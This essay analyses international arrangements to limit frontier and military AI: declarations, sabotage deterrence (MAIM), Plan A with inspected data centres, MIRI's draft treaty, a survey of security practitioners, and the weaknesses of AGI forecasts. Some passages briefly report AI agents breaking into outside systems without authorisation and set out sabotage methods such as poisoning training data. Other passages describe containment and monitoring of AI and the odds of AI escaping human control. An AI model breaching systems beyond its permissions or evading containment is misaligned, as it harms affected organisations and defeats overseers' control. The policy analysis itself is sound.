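Other governments have mostly produced declarations. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, many of them American allies, but China and Russia have not. Endorsing states say they will review the legality of their systems, test them throughout their life, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones, and be able to switch off any system that behaves in unintended ways.

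A sensible commander would want most of these measures anyway. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already required much of this, so the United States was mainly inviting other states to adopt its own practice. For a small ally with no policy on military AI, endorsement could lead to new testing rules, and the endorsing states have met to compare methods. But nobody inspects them, and outsiders can't easily check an army's claim that it has tested a system thoroughly. An early version of the declaration also called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out.

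A separate series of summits on responsible military AI, started by the Netherlands and South Korea, has lost the support of the United States and China. In The Hague in February 2023, both were among about 60 states that signed a general call to action. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 states endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", including the United States but not China. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed. They included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

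Whether a country endorses a declaration is a poor guide to how its military behaves. China declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, which called for human control over nuclear use, but agreed to much the same principle with Biden two months later. It may have objected to other parts of the text, or preferred to deal with Washington directly. The American refusal in 2026 fits better with a change in behaviour, because it came a month after the Pentagon ordered its "AI-first" build-up. But American commanders still kept their own rules on testing and human judgement.

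If the consensus talks in Geneva fail again, supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons may write one without the main producers. The landmine ban suggests that such a treaty could influence even countries that stay out, although mines are much easier to recognise than autonomous attacks. The treaty could also lose members, as the landmine ban has. Finland and the Baltic states left that ban because they have few soldiers and a much stronger neighbour, and countries in that position have some of the best reasons to want autonomous weapons.

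## Which arrangement could last until 2040, threats of sabotage or a verified agreement?

So far, no agreement between the United States and China limits how capable AI may become, but two detailed proposals would. In one, each country holds back because its rival threatens to sabotage any attempt to build superintelligence. In the other, the two countries sign an agreement and inspect each other's data centres. To last until 2040, either arrangement would have to survive several American elections and probably a change of leader in China.

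### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) set out the first proposal and named it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety wrote the paper with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI.

The case for relying on threats of sabotage rests on the fear that a state with the only superintelligence could dominate every other state or, if it lost control of the system, endanger them all. Its rivals would therefore have good reason to stop it. They also have the means, because training a frontier model takes huge data centers, a lot of electricity and a large staff. Spies can find these things and saboteurs can damage them. A leading state that understands this has less reason to race.

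A rival would first spy on the project, then sabotage it by bribing or blackmailing insiders to spoil the training data, or by having hackers quietly degrade the model. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling systems or power supply. Bombing the data centre would come later, though the three authors doubt that it would be needed. The last step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

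Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that the proposal is necessary and sufficient only if several assumptions hold. One is that rivals can tell when to act. This is harder to judge than with a missile launch, which happens at a definite moment, because AI takes over AI research gradually. A Chinese official reading METR's redacted report on Anthropic would have to decide whether models improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate justified sabotage, or whether to wait until they were improving at 3 times the earlier rate.

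Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to announce in advance how they would escalate and to let rivals see into their data centres. They say the stage to watch for is AI that improves itself without human researchers. These measures would help, but a government that lets its rival see into its data centres has already accepted part of a verified agreement.

Dispersed chips are also harder to disable. Suppose a country spreads a project evenly over ten sites and an attacker shuts down eight. If progress depends only on the number of chips, a year's work would then take five years. But a country that doubles its chips every year would regain its original number in a little over two years. The usual reply is that new sites take years to build, especially underground, so a rival could see the construction and act before it was finished. That is a fair answer for the next few years, but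 a weaker one for the 2030s, when a country may have many more data centres.

The threat of sabotage could also provoke the war it is meant to prevent. In the preventive-war model, a nuclear power might rationally attack data centres, but only if its leaders expected the conflict to stay limited. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose building data centres far from cities and relying on the lower steps of escalation for as long as possible. But secret sabotage is a poor warning, because a victim that thinks a programming error caused its model to fail will fix the error and carry on. A government could also make the opposite mistake and blame its rival for an accident, since AI agents broke into outside systems by themselves in 2026.

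Even if sabotage usually works, it may fail at least once by 2040. Suppose states make seven attempts at superintelligence by then, one every two years, and sabotage stops each with an independent probability of 90 per cent. The chance that it fails to stop at least one is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52 per cent. The threat of sabotage might improve these odds by deterring some attempts altogether. But states would also learn from each failure how to protect the next project, so threats of sabotage look more useful for gaining a few years than as an arrangement that lasts until 2040.

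### Plan A from 2027 to 2040

The second proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group describes it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of it, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the American government in the story makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as they would in reality and cheat when it benefits them.

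In the late 2020s, several shocks like the one over Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026 convince the US government that it can't control events while the AI race continues. Its analysts warn that China will take the lead if the United States slows down alone. AI dominates the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the US government proposes joint regulation to China. China agrees, partly because it shares some of the fears and partly because it is behind and would be better off with an enforced tie.

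Both countries declare their chips and stop training new models, though existing models keep running. After long negotiations, training resumes under a rule called "Total Research Transparency". Companies must publish their algorithms and let others use their models. They don't publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who had them could run the model without its safeguards.

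In the early 2030s, existing companies train stronger models in inspected data centres. A ceiling limits how capable the models may be, and both governments raise it at the same time. Most of the progress comes from more chips, and the world has about 100 times as much compute at the start of 2033 as in 2030. Other countries join and have little say in decisions, but they receive data centres, access to AI and a share of the new wealth.

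Growth then becomes a security problem. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese by 100 per cent, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise about ninefold in ten years. In the scenario, governments therefore confine the fastest growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. These growth rates are among the least believable parts of the scenario, but the case for inspecting data centres doesn't depend on them.

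In the mid-2030s, the ceiling stops rising at about the level of the greatest human experts. Developers use very large numbers of AI systems at that level for research on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the aims people intend. Until that research succeeds, they rely on containment. Data centres have such slow outside connections that copying a model out would take decades. Guards search people for storage devices, and AI systems from other companies watch for suspicious behaviour.

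In the story, governments trust the AI enough by about 2040 to give it the final say over a few matters, such as whether anyone may launch nuclear missiles. People still make ordinary policy. This would contradict Biden and Xi's 2024 statement that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Superintelligence arrives soon afterwards, ten years later than it would have without the deal. Alexander considers the date a storytelling convenience, and would wait until 2100 if the trusted AI advised it.

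The AI Futures Project considers all this "plausible enough to aim for", but Ryan Greenblatt, one of the authors, says it "isn't likely to happen", in a comment collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. As of July 2025, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) put the chance of such a treaty by 2040 at 40 per cent. The question covered any treaty that controls or monitors AI development, so Plan A itself must be considerably less likely.

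### Finding the chips and checking their use

The plan depends on knowing where the chips are. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies design advanced AI chips and few factories make them. Both governments could send auditors to the factories and allow sales only to licensed customers. By the plan's estimate, sales records and other evidence, such as the power use of large sites, would locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Owners would then have to move these chips to licensed sites open to the other side's inspectors.

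Public records cover far less than that share. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 500 systems, built from public information, and estimates that it covers 10 to 20 per cent of those in existence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with satellite images of sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates, and found that the two did not always match. Governments should do much better because they have customs data, spies and the power to demand sales records, but nobody has tested the 98.5 per cent figure.

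Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chips, another adds taps that record data passing between chips, and a third adds sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, including whistleblowers. If each layer missed a violation half the time and the misses were independent, all six would miss it only once in 64 cases. But a government that cheated would try to defeat several layers together, so the real miss rate would be higher.

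According to *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (2026), network taps to monitor traffic between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the price of the site, or under a million dollars for a 10-billion-dollar data centre. Tapping the much heavier traffic inside the building is harder, and operators would probably have to introduce those taps in stages. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to develop, so governments that wait for a crisis to start might have to negotiate without it.

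### How much a hidden project could do

In the scenario, the world has AI chips equal to about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit. Before the deal, China has about 8 per cent of the world's compute, or 16 million of these units. If 1.5 per cent of its chips went undeclared, it could hide

0.015 × 16 million = 240,000.

The United States, with about 80 per cent of the total, could hide 2.4 million chips at the same rate. The same percentage of missing chips would therefore worry Beijing much more than Washington, and Chinese negotiators might reasonably ask for a limit on the number instead.

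In the AI Futures Project's example, a hidden project has about 500,000 chips, while AI research done openly uses about half of the world's chips, or 200 times as many. The group infers from this gap that the hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. It also thinks that spies or informants would very probably find the project first. A reader added in the group's online discussion that chips may wear out after about five years, so the project would also need a hidden supply of new ones.

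The estimate is sensitive to the share of missing chips. The paper suggests that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If a similar rule applied to hidden projects, one with 5 per cent of a country's chips would move about 2.3 times as fast as one with 1.5 per cent, so work that took the smaller project ten years would take the larger one a little over four. A treaty that located 95 per cent of chips would then give the other side much less time to find a hidden project than one that located 98.5 per cent.

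### Making the deal reversible

Plan A lets both countries accumulate enormous amounts of compute, which becomes dangerous if the deal ends. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson describes compute growing about 100-fold by the start of 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. By the rule the paper uses, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take two weeks in 2033 (25 times faster) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times faster).

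Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China puts its new ones in Canada. The chips stop working unless the rival keeps sending them coded permission. If either country breaks the deal, the other can cut off permission and destroy the data centres. Plan A therefore also relies on a threat of sabotage, but the two sides have agreed beforehand what counts as a violation and put the targets within each other's reach.

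Davidson doubts that the threat would work. If detecting a violation took several days, the intelligence explosion might already be over. The violator could also copy its models elsewhere, disable the shut-off mechanism and send troops to defend its data centres. Enforcement would be even harder with three or more leading powers, because China might have to trust the United States to destroy European data centres, or the other way round.

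His biggest worry is that governments would be too afraid to carry out their threats. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking. Here the same fear could stop China from punishing an American violation, because the United States would destroy China's data centres in return. To prevent quick rebuilding, both would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the economy. The destruction would also leave China further behind. In the scenario's 2040, it has more than half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much in the reserves that would survive.

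Leaders who still believed that a race could kill everyone might carry out the threat anyway. Davidson suggests, as one possible fix, that AI systems could bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy. Automating the strikes would also contradict the understanding on human control that the US Treasury secretary described after the Shenzhen summit.

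Davidson would rather begin by freezing the number of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but they would find it very hard to scrap valuable data centres they had already built. However, algorithms leak more easily to hidden projects, and new ones may produce AI whose reasoning people can't read. Davidson thinks the choice is close, but he is probably right that governments should start with the option they can more easily change.

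### Sabotage, racing or a long pause

The AI Futures Project also sketches four alternatives. In Plan B, the United States sabotages Chinese AI to gain time for safety work. Unlike MAIM, this plan doesn't restrain the United States, so China would have strong reason to retaliate. In Plan C, the leading American developer uses some of its lead to work on safety, much as in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Plan D is a race at full speed. Mowshowitz thinks the world is still mostly on that path.

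Plan S stops the development of stronger AI for a long time. The authors take it seriously, but they expect even a well-run version to collapse within about ten years, after which the race would resume. They would rather use those years to make AI safer. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, expects Plan A to fail because people and AI working together would probably reach wrong answers about alignment. He still sees some value in attempting Plan A, because the attempt might persuade leaders to switch to Plan S.

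One critic in the online discussion proposed making a pause harder to reverse by destroying chip factories and the machines that equip them. The critic estimated that rebuilding the industry and training leading models again would take 10 to 20 years, during which governments could revive a failed deal. An AI Futures Project author replied that this might be as good as Plan A, or better. But a hidden stock of 100,000 chips could be decisive if nearly all other chips had been destroyed, while it gives little advantage when everyone else has millions.

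### A draft treaty with a fixed limit

The most fully drafted plan for a long pause comes from MIRI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Their November 2025 draft would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. People could keep using today's models.

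Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored site. Some arithmetic shows why the number is so low. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might get 40 per cent of that in practice. Sixteen chips would reach the lower threshold in

10²² / (16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 million seconds,

or about 18 days. To reach the upper one, they would have to run for about five years. The 240,000 chips in the earlier example would do it in about three hours. A hidden stock that gives little advantage under Plan A could therefore break this treaty's main limit before lunch. A violation would not by itself produce superintelligence, however, because 10²⁴ is far below what developers used for the leading models of 2026.

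The draft would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so intelligence agencies could keep track of them and inspectors could interview them. Punishments would start with sanctions and visa bans, but as under Plan A, states could go on to sabotage a dangerous project.

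| | Sabotage threats | Plan A | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | No fixed line | A ceiling on capability, raised jointly | 10²⁴ operations per training run, plus research bans |
| Number of chips | Not limited | Grows 100-fold by 2033 | Production continues under tracking |
| Main way to detect cheating | Spying | Inspectors and monitoring devices | Inspectors, spying, interviews and whistleblowers |
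| Response to cheating | Sabotage, then force | Destruction of data centres | Sanctions, then disruption |
| When superintelligence arrives | Unknown | 2040 | When experts know how to make it safe, perhaps after decades |

Scher and his co-authors admit that governments lack the political will for their agreement. They think it would work technically if governments adopted it now, but less well as AI improves. Other countries would also have to join. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that the next country would catch up perhaps two years into a joint American and Chinese pause.

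### If algorithms improve faster than inspectors can count chips

Better algorithms let developers achieve the same result with less compute, so a limit on compute weakens over time. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After five years, 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much as 2.4 × 10²⁶ do today, and the ban would permit models it was written to prevent. If rules on research cut the gain to 1.3 times a year, the improvement over five years would be less than fourfold. How long the treaty can last depends heavily on its research rules, which are much harder to enforce than limits on chips.

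Plan A relies partly on publication to slow research, because a company that must give its discoveries to competitors has less reason to fund them. Critics reply that researchers like to publish and that the first company to use an idea still gains. According to a participant in the AI Futures Project's discussion, Plan A co-author Romeo Dean has accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulators.

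Regulators would often struggle to limit algorithmic progress. A critic in the same discussion imagined an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about making its model smoother to use. American officials suspect that the model has also become more capable, but they have only 200 staff and many other complaints to handle. By the time they act, European and American companies have copied the method. The critic doubts that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, which seems plausible. Halving the pace would still help, but a threefold yearly gain would fall only to about 1.7-fold, which compounds to about fourteenfold over five years.

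Secrecy would not solve the problem either. If American and Chinese officials sat in each other's laboratories and kept discoveries from the public, both governments would still learn about a very efficient new method, and each could use it in a hidden project too small for inspectors to find. Under any of these agreements, inspections can work only while dangerous AI needs a lot of chips, and nobody knows whether it still will in 2040.

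### Who keeps the lead

The United States wants to stay ahead, and China may reject any treaty that keeps it behind. If neither gives way, no deal would satisfy both. Mowshowitz takes this objection seriously but answers that a deal would bring such large gains that the two sides could find a way to divide them, and that many peace treaties looked impossible until both sides signed.

Plan A resolves the dispute mostly in China's favour. China catches up in algorithms because everyone publishes them, and it nearly catches up in compute. Without the plan, it would fall further behind. The American government gives up a lead that it expects to grow, and gains protection against losing control of AI. It will think this a good trade only if it fears losing control of AI more than it fears China. As in the racing game, a sceptical government might need a side payment, but here that government could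 well be the one in the lead.

Davidson also argues that if the deal collapsed after ten years and nobody destroyed the data centres, China would have a much better chance of winning the race than it has today. An American president might fear this enough to refuse a deal that would probably hold. Keeping the shares of compute closer to their present levels would ease that fear but would make the deal less attractive to China.

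The interests of a country and its leaders may also differ. A reader of *AI 2040* observed that its plan would make ordinary Chinese people much richer but could weaken the Communist Party's hold on power. A supporter of the plan replied that Chinese leaders would be in even greater danger if the United States won the AI race. That argument can persuade those leaders only if they believe superintelligence is near, and so far they seem to treat AI as an important economic and military technology, much as the US government does.

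### Changes of government

If an American president signed the deal in 2029, voters could replace the governing party in 2032 and again in 2036. Xi Jinping would be 87 in 2040, so China would probably have a new leader too. If all three changes happened and each new leader had an 80 per cent chance of keeping the deal, it would have about a 51 per cent chance of surviving them all. If each leader had a 95 per cent chance of keeping it, the deal's chance of surviving would be about 86 per cent.

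Past agreements suggest that such failures are common. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted less than three years before a new American president left it. Successive treaties limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons lasted about three decades, until Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. Those treaties survived several changes of president, but they imposed much less on the two economies than an AI agreement would.

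The AI Futures Project expects its deal, Plan A, to end at some point, so it wants to use the time for alignment research. Payments to citizens and shares for other countries would give many people a reason to defend the deal. The November draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would be harder to sustain, because voters would have to give up new AI for perhaps decades. Plan A therefore probably has a better chance of lasting until 2040. But the November draft would do less damage if it broke down, because the world would have less spare compute and fewer unused algorithms, so the race might restart more slowly.

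### Exemptions for armed forces

Military users will want to keep their chips and programs away from foreign inspectors. Europe's AI rules already exempt them, and the Pentagon has fought a supplier that set limits on military use. A military exemption could easily undo the treaty. If the United States kept just 5 per cent of its chips for secret military work, it would have 8 million of them in 2029 in the scenario, 16 times as many as the hidden project in the AI Futures Project's example. China could not tell whether the US military was using them to plan supply convoys or to train a superintelligence.

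Armed forces may not need such a large exemption. They mostly use AI by running existing models, and the checks that Scher and colleagues propose first establish whether chips are running a model or training a new one. Inspectors could measure a military data centre's traffic and power use without reading military orders. Chips inside drones and missiles are too small and scattered to train a frontier model, so negotiators could leave most of them out of the agreement.

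An army would also want to update a model with secret data, for example on a new enemy radar. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment of text. Updating a model of 100 billion weights with a billion fragments would therefore take 6 × 10²⁰ operations, well below the November draft's lower threshold, so the army could do it without asking anyone.

The hard case is a defence ministry that wants to train its own frontier model, because it doesn't trust commercial ones or wants abilities that companies refuse to provide. Neither Plan A nor the November draft could let it do this in secret, since a secret military training run is what the other side fears most. The ministry would have to train the model under the common limit, with foreign inspectors watching, or do without it.

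## How likely are these futures, and how far can the scenarios be trusted?

A government's decision to sign an AI treaty, threaten sabotage or race will depend on how soon it expects very advanced AI and how dangerous it thinks that AI would be. Officials seldom publish such expectations. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports what 111 American practitioners told the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, in confidence between 30 April and 15 July 2026.

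IST invited 350 people, offered each $150, and asked more than 70 questions. Of those who answered, 87 per cent worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included retired generals, diplomats and intelligence officials, along with some academics and technical experts.

IST recruited respondents through its own professional networks and asked them to suggest others, so people who already worry about AI are probably overrepresented. The survey's funder, the Future of Life Institute, has published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. All respondents saw the answer options in the same order, which may have favoured those near the top. The survey closed before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's platform, so the answers may understate how worried the respondents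 were by the end of 2026.

### What the practitioners expect

Respondents' median best guess for the arrival of "AGI-like" systems, with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, was 2032. Their median for superintelligence was 2038, though twenty people said it would never happen. Eighty per cent of respondents expected AGI-like systems by 2035, which does not mean that they put the chance at 80 per cent. Respondents split evenly on whether reliable warning signs would come first, with 39 per cent confident and 39 per cent sceptical.

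Respondents gave a median estimate of 33 per cent for the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 per cent, a range so wide that the median means little. Respondents may have pictured different things, from an agent that escapes from a test to a machine that nobody can switch off. Most of them put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2050 below 5 per cent, so they evidently thought that most losses of control would not kill that many people. About a quarter put the chance of such a catastrophe at 10 per cent or more.

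The survey's most striking figure is easy to misread. IST's chief executive and Jack Shanahan, the retired general who complained about the AI debate in OpenAI's interviews, write in the foreword that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. That majority is 61 per cent of the 56 people who gave usable answers to both questions, or about 34 people, which is 31 per cent of the full sample. Nine of the 34 count only because they chose the same range for both answers. Many of those outside the 56 said they were too uncertain to name an acceptable risk, which is reasonable but doesn't show that they favour caution.

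On military use, 62 per cent of respondents ranked decision cycles too fast for human command among their top three concerns. They saw the best opportunities in cyber defence (73 per cent) and intelligence analysis (61 per cent). Like Richard Danzig, they thought armed forces would struggle more to absorb AI than to obtain it. They blamed a shortage of staff who understand AI, data scattered across systems that can't exchange it, and slow purchasing. One respondent expected the military with "the highest learning rate" to win even with slightly worse AI.

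Respondents could also choose which uses of AI they would put off limits:

| Proposed red line | Support |
|---|---|
| Only humans decide to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| No autonomous control of nuclear command systems | 89% |
| No autonomous military action that could escalate a conflict between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
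| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

Support is strongest for rules that require armed forces to give up the least, as it was for last century's arms agreements. Still, more than half support banning weapons that kill without human authorisation, which goes much further than the US government would go in Geneva.

A majority (61 per cent) also wanted the United States to seek arms control for AI-enabled weapons, and only 10 per cent were opposed. But they seem not to expect much from agreements. International coordination came last when they rated ways to prevent a catastrophe, with 44 per cent thinking it effective, compared with about three-quarters for testing and evaluation.

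Respondents agreed less about war. About 54 per cent thought AI would make escalation between the United States and China more likely, and 7 per cent thought it would make it less likely. When asked how AI would change conflict in general, 32 per cent were unsure, 23 per cent expected new great-power conflict, 19 per cent expected more frequent regional wars and 15 per cent expected no significant change.

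### Other forecasts of AGI

Other groups have given very different dates, partly because they were asked about different things. The table combines figures from Sarma and colleagues' review of AGI forecasting, the IST survey, and two personal forecasts in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2022 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2060 |
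| AI researchers | 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |
| Metaculus users | Early 2026 | General AI, by the website's own tests | About 2033 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | February 2026 | Full automation of coding | 2029 |
| Eli Lifland, co-author of *AI 2027* | February 2026 | The same | Early 2030s |
| US security practitioners | April to July 2026 | Human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains | 2032 |

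Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that their respondents' dates are close to those of professional forecasters. However, the Metaculus question they cite is about "weakly general" AI, which is an easier milestone than the one their respondents dated, human-level ability in every domain. The two groups therefore don't really agree, even though their dates are similar.

Most of these forecasts have moved to earlier dates. In 2020 the Metaculus crowd expected AGI in about 2070, and in under six years its forecast moved 37 years earlier. The crowd was badly wrong either in 2020 or in 2026. Individual forecasters have moved their dates in both directions. During 2025 Kokotajlo pushed his date back from about 2027 to about 2030, but by November 2026 he again expected an intelligence explosion in 2027. Forecasters should revise their views on new evidence, but a ministry that tied its budget to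 his median would have had to rewrite that budget twice in about a year.

### Why nobody can check the forecasters

Forecasters improve by finding out when they were wrong. No forecast of AGI's arrival has yet come true, so Sarma and colleagues found no track record by which to judge forecasters. An earlier analysis of 95 predictions about AI found experts' predictions indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. Forecasters also tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the forecast, though the evidence for this pattern is limited.

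Expertise in a subject does not guarantee skill at forecasting it. In the IST survey, respondents gave an early, a middle and a late date for AGI-like systems and for superintelligence. Nineteen of the 111 put these dates in an impossible order, such as a late date before the middle one, though two of them had probably reversed the labels. Forecasters with a good record on short-term questions may not do better here, since in one tournament they and the specialists still disagreed about AI's dangers after months of structured debate.

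Tests of AI progress also become less useful as models improve. One widely used exam covers 57 subjects, and human experts score about 90 per cent. GPT-3 scored about 43 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4 about 86 per cent in 2023. After that, the leading models' scores were so close that the exam could hardly rank them. Some of the gain may not reflect greater ability. When researchers removed one answer option from a question, GPT-4 could reproduce the missing option 57 per cent of the time, which suggests that it had seen the questions during training. An army that bought a planning system on its test scores could likewise overestimate what the system can do.

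Forecasts can also change what they predict. Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip kept doubling, and the chip industry then adopted his trend as a timetable, because any firm that fell behind it would lose. A forecast that China will soon overtake the United States in AI may attract money and political support that speed up the race. A frightening scenario may instead lead a government to prevent the disaster it describes. US Vice President Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*. If the worst events in that scenario never happen, nobody will know for certain whether it was wrong or helped prevent them.

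The RAND review has an unusual weakness because language models did the primary drafting. Sarma and colleagues checked the references, since some drafts cited papers that did not exist, and saw no sign that the models' errors pushed the analysis in a particular direction. But they also recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they forecast, and the models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which are such organisations. Omissions by the models are also harder to spot than factual errors, which are easy to check for.

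The review gives most weight to measurable inputs, such as growth in compute and investment, and to the general shift in forecasts towards earlier dates. It treats forecasts of a specific year as weak evidence. That seems right, although the inputs are less independent of the forecasts than they look, because the companies that invest most in AI also make some of the boldest forecasts.

### Why a detailed story persuades

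A scenario adds a further problem, because a reader may find each step believable and so believe the whole. Suppose that a story has five steps. A company automates AI research, a rival steals its model, the two governments stop talking, one of them attacks a data centre, and the other retaliates with missiles. If each step has a 70 per cent chance and they are independent, the chance of the whole chain is

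0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17.

The story would fail to come true five times out of six, even though most readers would call each step likely. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' website, similarly finds the basic elements of *AI 2027* individually plausible but the scenario as a whole unlikely.

People tend to judge a scenario more likely when it includes more detail. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 participants at a forecasting conference about the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and then that it and the United States would suspend relations. The second scenario can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the same suspension, but the forecasters gave it about three times the probability. The invasion provided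 a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

The arithmetic can also mislead in the other direction, because showing that one scenario is improbable doesn't show that the danger is small. In a good scenario, each step makes the next more likely. If the first step has a 70 per cent chance, and each of the four later steps has a 90 per cent chance once the previous one has happened, the whole chain has a 46 per cent chance. There may also be several routes to the same outcome. With four independent routes to war, each at 17 per cent, the chance that at least one leads there is about 52 per cent.

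Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, acknowledged this trade-off in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He explained that vague claims are more likely to come true, but that working through details yields specific hypotheses, even if a particular one is unlikely. The scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. In the discussion of *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a critical post, one co-author called the scenario roughly his 80th percentile for speed. He thus saw about a one in five chance that AI would advance at least that fast, before accounting for whether the scenario's political events would also happen.

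### How *AI 2027* has done so far

*AI 2027* is one of the few scenarios that can be graded, because it makes many dated, numerical predictions. Its authors graded it in February 2026 and found that AI had advanced in 2025 at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace on the measures they could quantify, while most of their qualitative predictions were on pace.

In the story, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 per cent of that pace, the same events would happen about 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected compute and staff to grow more slowly, so they adjusted the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

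The individual grades vary a lot. The scenario predicted that the best score on a test of real software problems would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue came to about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The scenario also predicted a gap of three to nine months between the leading American companies, but they were at most about two months apart. This error matters more than the one about the test score because the scenario is about who wins.

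The overall grade also depends on the graders' choices. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about compute, so the graders averaged by category to keep compute from dominating. A plain average of the predictions gives 75 per cent. The graders also admitted that a graph published with *AI 2027* contained an error. The length of coding tasks AI could handle grew at 66 per cent of the predicted pace when measured against that graph, but at 104 per cent when measured against a central run of the model behind the scenario.

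Critics and authors have argued over the weakest grade, 17 per cent for how much AI speeds up AI research. In a reply at Second Thoughts, one of the authors said the number is low mainly because they had overestimated how much AI was helping at the start, rather than because that help grew slowly. They made the estimate before METR published a trial in which experienced programmers took longer with AI tools, and nobody had a good measurement of the speedup, which affects the scenario's timing more than anything else.

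Other forecasters made similar mistakes about 2025. Respondents to a survey of AI forecasts expected a score of 88 per cent on the same software test by the end of the year, but the result was 81. They also predicted only about half the revenue that AI companies earned. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* expressed doubt that the overshoot should much change forecasters' views as a group. Good test scores and commercial success are evidently separate, and military value may be separate from both.

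By late 2026 the record was still mixed. A central run of the scenario's model projected that by the end of the year AI would complete coding tasks of about three working weeks with 80 per cent reliability. METR's November measurements were well short of that, at about one working week. But the scenario also projected that AI research would be going 1.9 times as fast by then, and METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate. These two figures measure somewhat different things, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence for METR's estimate. Even so, the estimate is some evidence against the prediction in *My AI Predictions for 2027* that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of 2027.

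People took *AI 2027* seriously largely because of Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, written in 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that he got nearly everything right. Scott Alexander, who wrote that post, helped write *AI 2027*, but he also lists misses. The 2021 scenario expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. The expected rise in AI propaganda did not appear. Both misses concern how governments and societies behave. The IST respondents still ranked automated disinformation second among AI's threats to the United States. They may be right about the coming years, but forecasters have predicted this danger too early before.

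A good forecast from 2021 is also somewhat weaker evidence of skill than it seems, because people remember the forecasts that came true. If fifty researchers had each written a scenario that year, the most accurate one would look impressive even if all fifty were guessing.

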